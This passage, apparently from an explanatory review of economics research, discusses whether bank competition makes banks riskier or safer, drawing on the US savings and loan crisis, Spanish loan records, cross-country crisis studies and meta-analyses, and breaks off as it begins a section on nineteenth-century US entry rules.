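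Large dividends attracted attention, so owners more often took money out through side deals. In 1988 Southmark, which owned San Jacinto Savings in Houston, gave the thrift a group of companies in exchange for property. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 it was clear that they were worth less than nothing. At Empire Savings, near Dallas, developers and thrift owners sold similar plots of land to one another at rising prices, which a friendly appraiser could cite to justify larger loans. Empire's assets grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and the thrift failed in March 1984.

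It is harder to say how much of the total loss came from looting. Akerlof and Romer list just over 100 thrifts that investigators most strongly suspected of fraud, with a total clean-up cost of $54 billion. That figure covers all the thrifts' losses, including old mortgage losses and honest mistakes, but leaves out looting that nobody investigated. In his published comments on the paper, the economist Robert Hall objected that Akerlof and Romer say much more about how thrifts exaggerated their income than about how much money reached the owners. Gregory Mankiw, the other discussant, noted that someone making a desperate bet would also be wise to take out what money he could in case it failed. He added that if oil prices had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, the Texas lenders might have looked far-sighted. The missing loan applications are still hard to explain as part of a gamble, but they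 could be a sign of incompetence as easily as of theft.

### Texas thrifts in the property slump

The most direct test of franchise value uses the Texas property slump. In *Banking market structure and financial stability*, Gan (2004) asked whether thrifts with fewer competitors had more franchise value, and then whether thrifts with more franchise value took less risk. The sample was 259 Texas thrifts, 187 of them in cities and their suburbs. Very few had a share price, so Tobin's q was not available. The slump reduced the average Texas thrift's return on assets from 0.22 per cent in 1984 to minus 0.22 per cent in 1986.

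Gan measured competition by the number of thrifts in a town, counting each additional thrift for less than the one before, and franchise value by a thrift's 1984 profit as a share of its assets. Like Furlong and Kwan, Gan used a predicted franchise value to explain risk. Gan predicted it from the number of thrifts in the town, past profits, and other facts about the thrift and the town.

The first measure of risk was the share of a thrift's assets invested directly in property. These investments were usually small, but the thrift often made large loans to the same projects. The second measure was the share of brokered deposits, which are savings that brokers collect around the country and place wherever the interest rate is highest. A thrift that pays such high rates has to earn high returns to cover them. Both measures reflect choices that managers made in advance, whereas the overdue loans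 and stock-price swings used in many studies of banks also depend on luck.

Urban thrifts with more competitors were less profitable, but the number of bank branches in town made no clear difference. Among rural thrifts, the number of competitors did not clearly matter, but 85 per cent of them were alone in their town, so there was little to compare. Even in the cities, all the variables together, including the number of competitors, explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in profit.

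For the second question, Gan used a prediction from Marcus's model and others. When a shock wipes out a bank's current profits, the bank should move to one extreme, playing safe to survive if it has good prospects and gambling if it has few. Thrifts should therefore become less alike in a slump, and the link between low franchise value and high risk should strengthen.

Texas thrifts did become less alike between 1984 and 1987, as the average share of brokered deposits rose from 4.0 to 7.7 per cent of assets and the gap between the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth doubled. Neither figure rose in the rest of the country. Urban thrifts with higher predicted franchise value were less likely to increase their property investments or to fail. During 1986 and 1987, an extra percentage point of predicted profit was associated with about 0.65 points less direct property investment than in other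 years, which is large compared with the 1987 urban average of 2.7 per cent. The results for brokered deposits were similar but weaker.

Gan concludes that both hypotheses hold, but the second holds only in some conditions. The study found no reliable link between the level of franchise value and risk outside the slump. Franchise value also did not predict which thrifts failed, since those that failed had slightly higher predicted franchise value than those that survived. Gan suggests this was because regulators left many hopeless thrifts open. That is plausible, but it means the study shows what thrifts chose to do and does not show that franchise value kept them from failing.

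A further problem is that Gan uses the size and growth of a town to predict franchise value but does not control for them separately when explaining risk. The towns with the most thrifts were large cities such as Houston, where builders had put up far too many offices and many developers were looking for loans. If the boom and slump were worse in these cities, the local property market could explain some of the apparent effect of low franchise value. Thrifts that opened after 1984 had no established franchise and took significantly more risk than the rest, as the hypothesis predicts, but someone planning to loot a thrift might also start a new one.

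### Stock-owned and mutual thrifts

Mutual and stock-owned thrifts faced the same rise in interest rates and lost the same ceilings on deposit rates. But a mutual's managers could not easily take the gains from a risky strategy, and could lose their jobs if it failed. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits at stock-owned thrifts varied more than those at mutuals between 1982 and 1988, and that mutuals that converted to stock ownership moved into riskier assets. Akerlof and Romer cite his earlier finding that 26.8 per cent of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 per cent of mutuals.

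The conversions are especially informative because regulators approved one only if the thrift had positive net worth, so a thrift that took more risk soon afterwards was probably not gambling for resurrection. Its new owners might have cared too little about its franchise, or they might have meant to loot it. Esty (1997), in *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, compared two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted to stock ownership and only then took more risk. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it failed. This is a single case, but it is the kind of evidence that Hall found missing.

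Owners who wanted to take risks may have chosen stock ownership for that reason, so the change may not have caused the whole difference. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found that small mutuals again failed much less often than stock thrifts of similar size from 2007 to 2013, even after allowing for local economic shocks and other differences between them.

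Akerlof and Romer use the comparison to estimate how much of the crisis's cost was avoidable. If every thrift had lost money at the same rate as the mutuals after 1982, the crisis would have cost just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars, compared with an actual $140 billion. So more than half of the cost came from the heavier losses of the stock thrifts. Lost rents alone cannot explain that difference, since the mutuals had lost the same rate ceilings. Lost rents could have contributed only where someone could profit from the risk.

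### Lost rents or lost capital?

Mutual savings banks held similar assets to thrifts and suffered the same rise in interest rates, but the FDIC insured them. The FDIC had the money to close the banks that failed, and it restricted what the weak survivors could do. From 1981 to 1986 it spent about $7 billion on them. Akerlof and Romer calculate that, at the same cost per dollar of assets, the thrifts would have cost about $28 billion. Firm supervision therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage, even where rents and capital had both disappeared. Hall replied that tighter supervision would have reduced the losses whether their cause was looting, gambling or bad management.

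Competition and gambling also reinforced each other. Insolvent thrifts in Texas offered such high deposit rates that sound banks and thrifts there had to pay at least half a percentage point more than those elsewhere to keep their customers. This reduced the profits of careful lenders, so some of the lost franchise value was a result of gambling, not its cause. Gan partly avoids this problem by measuring profits in 1984, but by then insolvent thrifts had been bidding for deposits for two years.

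The crisis therefore gives the hypothesis only limited support. The first wave of losses had nothing to do with franchise value, and most of the later cost is easier to explain by insolvency, insured deposits and unmonitored owners. The best evidence for the hypothesis covers only Texas thrifts in a severe slump, when those with better prospects were less likely to increase their risks. Even this evidence does not fully separate the effect of lost rents from that of lost capital, because Gan had only book figures for capital, and a Texas thrift in the 1980s could look solvent on its books long after its capital was gone.

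## Spanish bank loans and the argument that competition makes banks safer

The managers of the Texas thrifts in Gan's study chose their own risks by investing directly in property, whereas with an ordinary loan the borrower decides what to do with the money. Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that accounting for the borrower's choice was necessary and could reverse the theory's conclusion that competition makes banks riskier. They called the existing evidence "mixed" and thought the theory had given regulators and central bankers too low an opinion of competition. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), they also said the theory had encouraged mergers as a remedy for unstable banks.

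### Borrowers who choose their own risk

A firm that borrows from a bank has the same reason to gamble as a bank that borrows from its depositors. Suppose a builder borrows $100 for a year and can choose between two projects. The safer one pays $120 nine times in ten, and the riskier one pays $126 six times in ten. If the project fails, it pays nothing and the builder defaults. The bank cannot see which project he chooses.

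| Loan rate | Builder's expected profit, safer project | Builder's expected profit, riskier project | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $14.40 | $13.20 | 10% (he chooses the safer project) |
| 10% | $9.00 | $9.60 | 40% (he chooses the riskier project) |

The builder pays the interest only if his project succeeds, so the extra $6 costs him $5.40 on average with the safer project but only $3.60 with the riskier one. That difference is enough to make him switch to the riskier project. The bank has caused the extra risk by charging more, even though its own attitude to risk has not changed.

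Boyd and De Nicolò built a model of a whole banking market on this idea. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, extended it. The argument has four steps:

1. Banks collect insured deposits and lend them to entrepreneurs. A bank cannot observe how risky a project is, but it knows how entrepreneurs will respond to the loan rate.
2. When there are few banks, each one limits its lending, which keeps loan rates high.
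3. Entrepreneurs who pay a high rate choose projects that earn more if they succeed but fail more often.
4. When more banks enter, total lending grows and loan rates fall. Entrepreneurs choose safer projects, fewer loans default and fewer banks fail.

New banks also compete for deposits, so deposit rates rise and each bank's franchise shrinks, as in the model by Hellmann and colleagues. But this model, as De Nicolò and Lucchetta explain, applies the franchise-value argument to borrowers as well as banks. Competition transfers some of the bank's rents to its borrowers, who become more careful because they have more to lose. The bank can influence the risk only through the loan rate, and under fairly standard assumptions it does best to lower that rate as competitors arrive.

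Real banks can also change their risk by choosing whom to lend to and how closely to watch the loan. Wagner (2010), cited in Arping's *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (2014), showed that competition for loans may increase risk after all if banks can also choose how risky their loans are. For example, a bank whose existing customers have become safer could start lending to a riskier group.

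The effect of competition also depends on how the cost of checking borrowers changes with the amount a bank invests. De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2011), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, found that if this cost rises in proportion to investment, more competition for deposits makes the bank riskier. If the cost is fixed, competition makes the bank safer, because higher deposit rates attract more savings and the bank can spread the cost over more loans. Banks in this version do not need to compete for borrowers for risk to fall.

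Boyd and colleagues let banks buy government bonds as well as lend. A bank with very few competitors may then prefer not to lend. If it charged a high loan rate, its borrowers would take so much risk that their defaults would endanger the profits it earns from depositors. By holding only bonds, it keeps those profits and cannot fail. These rents make the bank cautious, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts, but businesses get no credit. In this model, more competition reliably reduces failures only once there are enough banks.

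They tested the model on about 2,500 small, rural American banks in 2003 that each operated in a single local market. They measured safety with the Z-score, which is the sum of a bank's capital ratio and its return on assets, divided by the volatility of that return. A higher score means the bank is further from failure. Banks in more concentrated markets, where a few banks held most of the business, had lower scores, although they earned higher profits and held a smaller share of their assets in loans.

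These results fit the model, but they come from a single year and do not show what happens when a new bank enters. A thinly populated area may support only one or two banks and may also depend on one crop or one employer. Its banks could then be riskier for reasons unrelated to the rates they charge.

### Fewer defaults but less interest

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, agreed that borrowers take less risk when loans are cheaper. They objected that lower loan rates also reduce the interest a bank earns on its good loans, which it needs to cover the losses on its bad ones. Competition for loans therefore makes a bank safer through the risk-shifting effect, as borrowers choose safer projects and default less, but less safe through the margin effect, as the loans that are repaid earn less interest.

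Suppose a bank has no capital, pays depositors 2 per cent and loses 45 per cent of the amount lent on every default. If it charges a loan rate of r and a share x of its borrowers default, it can repay its depositors as long as

(1 − x)(1 + r) + 0.55x ≥ 1.02.

This rearranges to

x ≤ (r − 0.02)/(r + 0.45).

The numerator is the bank's profit on a loan that is repaid. The denominator is the cost of a default, which is the lost interest plus the part of the loan the bank does not recover. At a loan rate of 10 per cent, the bank survives as long as no more than 14.5 per cent of its borrowers default. At 4 per cent, the limit falls to 4.1 per cent.

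Now suppose that competition reduces the loan rate from 10 to 4 per cent, and that average defaults fall from 6 to 4 per cent. The loans are safer, but the bank is more fragile. Before, it could survive more than twice its average default rate, whereas now even an average year almost ruins it. Suppose also that one year in five is a recession, in which defaults are double their average, and that they are three-quarters of the average in other years. In a recession, the bank would survive defaults of 12 per cent at the old loan rate but fail with defaults of only 8 per cent at the new one.

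The answer depends on how correlated defaults are, meaning how much borrowers tend to default at the same time. In the model by Boyd and De Nicolò, defaults are perfectly correlated, so either every borrower repays or none does. If none does, a bank without capital fails whether it charged 4 per cent or 10, because it collects no interest. The margin effect disappears, and the bank's chance of failure equals its borrowers' chance of default. In the example, competition would reduce that chance from 6 to 4 per cent, making the bank safer.

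The opposite extreme is a bank with a very large number of loans that default independently. Almost exactly the average share would default every year, and in the example the bank would survive at either loan rate, though only just at 4 per cent. Real borrowers are somewhere in between. They share the same economy, so bad years occur, but most still repay in a bad year, and their interest payments can determine whether the bank survives.

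With imperfect correlation, Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the relationship between the number of banks and the risk of failure is generally U-shaped. Starting from a market with very few banks, new entrants first reduce the risk because borrowers become much safer. As more banks enter, loan rates approach deposit rates and the margin disappears. At that point a small number of defaults is enough to make a bank fail, so further entry increases the risk. Adding a third loan rate to the example gives this pattern:

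| Competition | Loan rate | Average defaults | Defaults in a recession | Most defaults the bank can survive | Outcome in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 14% | 28% | 23.0% | fails |
| Moderate | 10% | 6% | 12% | 14.5% | survives |
| Strong | 4% | 4% | 8% | 4.1% | fails |

The result in the first row depends on borrowers responding strongly to a very high loan rate. If average defaults rose only to 8 per cent at that rate, the bank would survive a recession, and competition would only make it less safe. If the relationship is U-shaped, studies of different markets can reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because more competition makes banks safer in a market with few banks and less safe in one with many.

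Capital makes the margin less important, but the pattern remains. If the bank funds $8 of every $100 it lends with its owners' money, it survives a recession at all three loan rates. Afterward, the owners have $5.08 left at the highest rate, $9.56 at the middle one and $6.24 at the lowest. The bank facing moderate competition ends the year with more capital than it started with, while the other two have less protection against a second bad year.

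The margin effect and the franchise-value hypothesis both imply that profitable banks fail less often, but the margin effect would protect a bank even if its owners did not care about future profits. Evidence that banks with market power are safer therefore does not by itself show that rents make banks more careful.

### What the Spanish loan records show

*How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013) tested these theories with unusually detailed data. The Spanish central bank registers every loan above €6,000 made by any bank operating in Spain, which covers practically all business lending. It also collects the interest rates each bank charges on new loans and pays on new deposits. An earlier version of the study, *How Does Competition Impact Bank Risk-Taking?* (2007), describes both sources.

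They measured each bank's risk by the share of its business loans that were non-performing, meaning the borrower had stopped paying as agreed. They focused on business loans because the theories of Boyd and De Nicolò and of Martinez-Miera and Repullo are about firms that choose their own risks. Studying one country also meant that every bank recorded bad loans the same way.

The study measured competition in two ways. The first was market concentration, using measures such as the number of banks in a market and the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of their percentage market shares. Four equal banks give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and ten equal banks give 1,000. Concentration can be a poor guide to competition, since two large banks may compete fiercely and twenty small ones may leave one another's customers alone. The study therefore also used the Lerner index, which is price minus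 marginal cost, divided by price, and directly measures how far a bank can price above marginal cost. Separate measures for loans and deposits distinguished power over borrowers from power over savers.

In the published study, Jiménez and colleagues found a curved relationship between measures of concentration and bad loans in both the loan and deposit markets, which they interpret as support for Martinez-Miera and Repullo. When they used the Lerner index instead, banks with more power over borrowers had fewer bad loans, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts and contrary to Boyd and De Nicolò. Power over depositors did not have this effect.

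The result for concentration is the less reliable of the two. In the 2007 version, concentration had no clear effect on bad loans, and there was little sign of a U-shape. The central bank's summary of the 2010 working paper also reports no effect. The U-shape appeared only in the published version, so it may depend on details of the method. It also differs slightly from the curve that Martinez-Miera and Repullo predicted. In their model, defaults keep falling as banks enter, and only the risk of bank failure rises again. In the table above, average defaults fall from 14 to 6 to 4 per cent, even though the bank in the last row is no safer than the one in the first.

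The Lerner result appeared in 2007 and again in the published study. It is fairly strong evidence against the idea that power over borrowers leads to more bad loans, at least in Spain. It is weaker evidence that banks were protecting their rents, because a bank that fails loses its profits from depositors as well as from borrowers, and the prospect of losing either should make its owners careful. Earlier theorists were mostly concerned with competition for deposits. If only power over borrowers reduced bad loans, the reason may have more to do with how banks choose their borrowers.

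The 2007 version summarises two theories of this kind. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1986) argued that competition reduces what a bank can earn by identifying good borrowers, so banks put less effort into finding them. Broecker (1990) showed that the average quality of borrowers falls as the number of banks rises. One reason might be that an applicant rejected by one bank can try the next. If each bank wrongly accepts one bad applicant in ten, independently of the other banks, a bad applicant who keeps applying has a 19 per cent chance of getting a loan when there are two banks, 41 per cent when there are five and 65 per cent when there are ten. More competition could therefore produce more bad loans even if every bank were as cautious as before. Bofondi and Gobbi (2004) found that loan defaults in Italy increased with the number of banks in a market.

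The way Jiménez and colleagues measured market power could also have produced part of the result. A bank may charge a high rate because it has few competitors or because its borrowers are risky. To separate the two, they used the loan register to estimate how much of each bank's rate was compensation for risk, and subtracted it. This correction was necessary but is hard to get exactly right. Suppose two banks have equal market power, and both charge 7 per cent on loans that cost them 3 per cent apart from the risk. If the correction removes one percentage point from the bank with few bad loans and two from the bank with many, their Lerner indexes are 50 and 40 per cent. If one point was the right correction for both, the safer bank looks more powerful only because the riskier bank's correction was too large. A correction that was too small would instead hide a real link between market power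 and fewer bad loans.

Bad loans are also a delayed measure of risk, because a reckless loan can look sound for years if the economy is growing and the borrower can refinance. The first version of the study came out in September 2007, so its data predate the property crash that led to a restructuring of Spain's savings banks. Salas and Saurina (2003) had already repeated Keeley's test in Spain and found that banks with a higher Tobin's q had more capital and fewer bad loans. That finding has the same weakness as the American ones, because existing bad loans can lower q.

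### Safer loans at banks that fail more often

Even a perfect measure of bad loans would not show which banks were most likely to fail. In Arping's model, stronger competition for deposits can lead a bank to make safer loans, yet it always makes the bank more likely to fail. The later version, *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* (2019), has the same result.

In the earlier example based on Hellmann and colleagues, the gamble failed one time in ten whatever interest the bank paid its depositors. In Arping's model, the return on the bank's loans can take any value in a range, depending partly on the economy and partly on how carefully the banker monitors the loans. The bank fails if the return and its capital together are too small to repay the depositors. When savers can move their money elsewhere more easily, the bank has to pay them more, so it fails at some returns that would previously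 have been just enough.

As in the model by Hellmann and colleagues, higher deposit rates reduce the bank's franchise value and leave the insurer with more of any loss, and both effects make the banker less careful. But higher rates also bring the bank closer to failure, so extra care is more likely to determine whether it survives.

In Arping's model, 1 per cent more monitoring reduces the chance of failure by about 1 per cent of its current level. If a bank has a franchise worth $20 and a 10 per cent chance of failing this year, that extra monitoring cuts the chance by about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 2 cents to the owners. If competition doubles the chance of failure to 20 per cent and reduces the franchise to $15, the same extra monitoring cuts the chance by about 0.2 points and is worth 3 cents. The owners then have a stronger reason to be careful, even though the franchise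 is smaller. If competition had reduced the franchise to $8, the extra monitoring would be worth only 1.6 cents, and the owners would have less reason to be careful, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts.

Arping proves that in this model the loss of margin always outweighs any improvement in monitoring. If the bank with the $15 franchise increases its monitoring by 10 per cent, its chance of failure falls from 20 per cent to about 18, still far above the original 10. The proof depends on how loan returns are modelled, and Arping does not test the result on data, but the two effects do not require unusual assumptions.

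Competition also changes how much capital banks choose to hold. In the model, a very profitable bank holds more than the regulator requires, because the capital protects its franchise. A bank under strong competition holds only the required minimum. If the regulator sets that minimum high enough, even this bank may hold more than it has to, because its owners then have their own money to lose.

Improving loans can therefore mislead a supervisor, since bankers may have become more careful because thinner margins have brought their banks closer to failure. A low failure rate can also mislead, because high margins can keep a careless bank open. To find out whether competition makes banks fail, researchers have to look at failures and crises as well as loans.

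## Bank concentration and crises across countries

Banking crises are rare, so economists usually study them by comparing many countries. Their results conflict, partly because they measure several different things and call all of them competition.

### What the studies measure

Concentration is the share of a country's banking that its largest banks hold, usually the top three. Market power is a bank's ability to charge more than its costs, which the Lerner index measures. Ease of entry is how readily a new bank can open or an existing one can move into a new market. These do not always go together. Three banks may hold 80 per cent of a country's deposits and still earn thin margins because a foreign bank could soon enter the market, while two hundred banks may all earn comfortable margins because the law bars each from operating outside its own town. Franchise value depends on how large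 a bank's margins are and how long they will last, so concentration is only an indirect guide to it.

In *Bank competition and stability* (2013), Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens compared several of these measures in 79 countries between 1994 and 2009. A country's average Lerner index tended to be higher where the three largest banks had a bigger share, but was not clearly linked to the Herfindahl index. On the H-statistic, another common measure, countries with fewer banks looked more competitive.

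The H-statistic is the percentage by which a bank's revenue rises when the prices of all its inputs, such as deposits and staff, rise by 1 per cent. Under perfect competition it equals 1, because banks have no spare profit to absorb the increase and must pass all of it on. For a monopolist it is zero or negative, because the monopolist was already charging the most profitable price and loses business by charging more. This reasoning assumes that the market is in equilibrium, which is doubtful in the years around a banking crisis.

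Safety is just as hard to measure. Bad loans are a poor guide to which banks will fail, and the Z-score is calculated for each bank separately. Suppose each of twenty banks has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each year and the others can take over its customers. If they all hold the same kinds of loan and fail together, no bank fails in most years, but the whole system collapses about once every twenty years. Every bank could have the same Z-score in both cases. Counting crises would reveal the difference, but most countries have had too few for the count to be informative.

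### Four early comparisons

Four studies used different combinations of these measures. *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) and *Are competitive banking systems more stable?* (Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe, 2009) counted systemic crises, in which much of a country's banking system is in trouble at once. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, 2009) and a 2006 working paper by Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, which also contained their American results, studied individual banks.

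| Study | Sample | Measure of competition | Measure of safety | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine | 69 countries, 1980–1997 | Share of the largest banks; rules on entry and activities | Systemic crises | Fewer crises where banking was concentrated, and also where the rules made competition easier |
| Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe | 45 countries, 1980–2005 | H-statistic | Systemic crises and the time until one | Fewer and later crises where banks competed harder |
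| Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal | About 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries, 1993–2004 | Concentration | Z-score | Banks in concentrated markets were closer to failure |
| Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss | 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries | Several measures, including the Lerner index | Bad loans, Z-score and capital | Banks with more market power had riskier loans but were safer overall |

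The first result looks contradictory only if concentration is the opposite of competition. In a follow-up, *Bank concentration and fragility* (2007), Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine found that concentrated systems still had fewer crises after controlling for the rules on competition. They concluded that concentration was a proxy for something other than weak competition, perhaps the larger and better-diversified banks that concentrated systems tend to have. A bank that lends across a whole country can survive a bad harvest in one region, which the single-town American banks of the 1920s often could not. If that is the explanation, concentrated systems had fewer crises for a reason unrelated to rents, and the result for entry rules counts against the competition-fragility view.

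Boyd and his co-authors found the opposite, that more concentration went with more risk, but they studied a different group of countries and measured the risk of individual banks. Both results could be right. If a government reliably rescues its few large banks, for example, those banks may take bigger risks while the country avoids a full crisis.

The result of Schaeck and his co-authors has not held up well, and it is weak support for the competition-stability view. In *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?*, Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020) reproduced it exactly from the original data. But the link between the H-statistic and crises was no longer statistically significant when they used updated versions of the same statistics. It was also small and insignificant when they extended the period to 2011 or used the Z-score instead of crises.

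Berger and his co-authors found that banks with more market power made riskier loans but were safer overall. This fits Arping's model, in which competition can improve a bank's loans while making the bank more likely to fail. Berger and his co-authors' explanation is that banks with market power hold more capital, which offsets some of the extra risk in their loans. The franchise-value hypothesis predicts that owners will add capital to protect a valuable franchise, but a profitable bank also builds up capital by keeping some of its earnings, whether or not its owners worry about failure. Studies also disagree about which banks hold more capital. Schaeck and Čihák, in later work, found that banks hold more of it where competition is stronger.

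### Why the link is stronger in some countries

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens asked where competition and risk are most closely linked. They related each bank's Z-score to its Lerner index in the previous year and compared banks only with others in the same country and year, so a recession or legal change that affected every bank in a country equally could not produce the result. On average, a Lerner index one standard deviation (14 percentage points) lower went with a Z-score 28 per cent lower.

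Profits enter both measures, so some of this link could come from how they are calculated. In an earlier draft, Beck and colleagues (2011) therefore looked at the parts of the Z-score separately. Banks with more market power had higher profits, but also more capital and steadier profits. They found no clear link between market power and bad loans. One reason may be that bad loans reduce a bank's income and so lower its Lerner index, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

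The Z-scores should be read with some caution. Taken literally, the average for Switzerland implies that a typical bank's profits would have had to fall by more than 140 standard deviations to use up its capital. The figure for Uruguay is about 11. Scores as high as Switzerland's are possible because volatility is calculated from only three years of accounts and banks can smooth their reported profits, so a high score may mean only that those three years were calm.

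Comparing neighbouring banks also doesn't directly show how a change in competition would affect their safety, which is what a regulator needs to know. Suppose two banks both charge 6 per cent on loans, but one has a marginal cost of 4.8 per cent and the other 5.4 per cent. Their Lerner indexes are 20 and 10 per cent. The first bank may be safer because it is better run, but a regulator can learn little from that about what would happen if a new competitor pushed both banks' loan rates down to 5.7 per cent. Beck and his co-authors also compared each bank with itself over time and still found the link, which makes fixed differences in management a less likely explanation. Worsening management could still explain it, since a bank's margins and safety would decline together.

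The average conceals large differences between countries. In the draft, most of the 79 countries had a positive link between market power and safety, but in some it was clearly negative, and in the country with the strongest link it was more than three times the average. Rich and poor countries did not fall neatly into separate groups. Several national characteristics went with a stronger link:

- Generous deposit insurance. Coverage ranged from less than a fifth of a country's income per person to more than 20 times that income. The link was more than twice as strong at the generous end of this range as at the other (comparing the 90th and 10th percentiles). This is what the franchise-value hypothesis predicts, because insured depositors have little reason to restrain a bank whose franchise is shrinking.

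- Strict limits on activities. Where the law keeps banks out of insurance, securities or property, a bank that loses its margin on loans has fewer other ways to earn money, so it may take more risk in lending.

- Banks with similar sources of income. Governments find it hard to let many banks fail together, so banks that resemble one another may expect a rescue. Theory does not point only one way here, though. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, competition does less harm when borrowers tend to default together, and similar banks are likely to have such borrowers.

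- Good records of borrowers' past defaults. Borrowers who know that other lenders will hear about a default have a reason to be careful at any loan rate. Lower rates then do less to make loans safer, while competition still reduces the bank's franchise value.

To see how much these conditions matter together, Beck and his co-authors simulated a country that reacted to the 2007–2009 crisis with more generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on banks' activities, and whose banks became more alike. In that simulation, a one-standard-deviation fall in market power was associated with a 37 per cent lower Z-score, compared with 17 per cent in an average country. These figures measure how strongly competition and risk are linked and exclude the reforms' direct effects, such as the runs that deposit insurance can prevent.

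In theory, strict capital rules should weaken the link, but in the draft they strengthened it under one estimation method and had no clear effect under another. Beck and his co-authors did find a stronger link at banks that made losses shortly before disappearing from the data, which they attribute to gambling by banks with little left to lose. They also found that very high market power went with more risk, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo predict, but this was statistically clear only above a Lerner index of about 33 per cent, and just 5 per cent of the observations were that high.

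### The average of many studies

Zigraiova and Havránek (2016) statistically combined 598 estimates from 31 studies in a meta-analysis, *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?* They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely competition and stability move together after allowing for the other factors in the study. A positive number means that more competition goes with more stability. The average was −0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.023. By one common standard in economics, a partial correlation must be at least 0.07 to count as even a small effect.

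Zigraiova and Havránek also looked for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals hold back unwelcome results. Without it, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. Here the imprecise estimates were skewed towards the competition-fragility view, which suggests that some results favourable to competition went unpublished. Correcting for the bias moved the average to between 0.005 and 0.086, depending on the method. When they gave most weight to the methods they considered best, the estimate was 0.022 for all countries and 0.096 for developed ones, so any benefit from competition was still small.

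Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) repeated the exercise in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*. They re-entered the data from the original studies by hand and added 762 estimates from 35 other studies. The average of all 1,360 estimates was again −0.001. The evidence of publication bias was weaker, since most of the tests that had found it were no longer statistically significant.

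The replication gave less support to the explanations of why studies disagree. Bandaranayake and colleagues clearly confirmed only two of the 13 conclusions that Zigraiova and Havránek had listed about the effects of data and methods. One was that studies using the H-statistic tend to give results more favourable to competition. They did not confirm that the same is true of studies that count crises instead of using a continuous measure such as the Z-score. The choice of measure can clearly change the answer within a single study, but nobody has reliably shown how much of the disagreement across the literature it explains.

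The average estimate can be close to zero even if competition affects bank risk in some countries. The 598 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.09, so many were large enough to count as at least a small positive or negative effect. If competition makes banks safer in some countries and riskier in others, as Beck and his co-authors found, these effects will tend to cancel out in the average. About 42 per cent of the estimates also relied on concentration, which may not measure competition at all. And a partial correlation shows how consistently two things move together, not how large the effect is. In a sample of 50,000 observations, an estimate five times its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet its partial correlation is only about 0.02.

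More recent work has not settled the disagreement. De Nicolò's 2025 paper covers only American holding companies. In his earlier international study with Zotova, a high Tobin's q was associated with more risk, which conflicts with the average result of Beck and his co-authors. But De Nicolò and Zotova looked only at listed banks, whereas Beck's study included unlisted ones and used the Lerner index, which does not depend on share prices.

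### Crises also change competition

Bank concentration can affect the risk of a crisis, but crises can also change concentration. Suppose a country has ten equal banks, so the top three hold 30 per cent of the market. Four fail in a crisis and the other six share their business equally, which raises the top three's share to 50 per cent. If the next ten years are calm because the weakest banks have gone, the data will show a concentrated system with no crises, even though concentration did nothing to prevent one. Concentration can also look more harmful than it is if a government merges failing banks into larger ones before they collapse, because concentration then rises where banks are already weak.

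Entry rules have a similar problem, since a government may open its market when its banks are strong and protect them when they are in trouble. Easy entry would then be associated with fewer crises even if new competitors had no effect on them. Beck and his co-authors used the previous year's measure of competition, but this helps only if the trouble had not already begun by then, and bad loans can take several years to appear.

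These studies are still good evidence against the claim that competition makes banks riskier everywhere, or safer everywhere. A strong effect in the same direction in every country would have been hard to miss in 1,360 estimates, even with poor measures. But a government cannot use these studies to predict what would happen if it licensed another bank. To estimate that, researchers need cases in which entry became easier for reasons unrelated to the health of the banks, and some changes in banking law come close.

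## Entry rules as experiments: nineteenth-century towns and interstate banking

The cleanest test would be to make it harder to open a bank in randomly chosen towns, then compare the banks already there with those in other towns. Nobody has run that experiment, and comparing towns without random assignment can mislead. Thriving towns attract new banks and also have more demand for loans, as *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) points out, so lending may grow fastest where there are the most banks even if competition has no effect on it. Banks in a town with a land boom may also be riskier for reasons unrelated to how many banks there are.

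A law can sometimes stand in for the lottery if it changes how easily banks can open, for reasons unrelated to the health of the local banks, and changes little else. The branching laws that Keeley used only partly meet these conditions, because they also let banks merge and spread their loans over a wider area.

### A threshold at 6,000 inhabitants

Between the Civil War and the founding of the Federal Reserve in 1913, a bank with a federal charter, called a national bank, could have only one office. A new national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a larger one, and the minimum rose again at 50,000 people. Once open, the bank could take as many deposits as it could attract, so the rule restricted entry without limiting debt. More than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum capital.

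Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared towns on either side of the 6,000 line:

1. They took towns that had fewer than 6,000 people at one census and at least one national bank by the next. In all of them a new bank had needed $50,000 for the past ten years.
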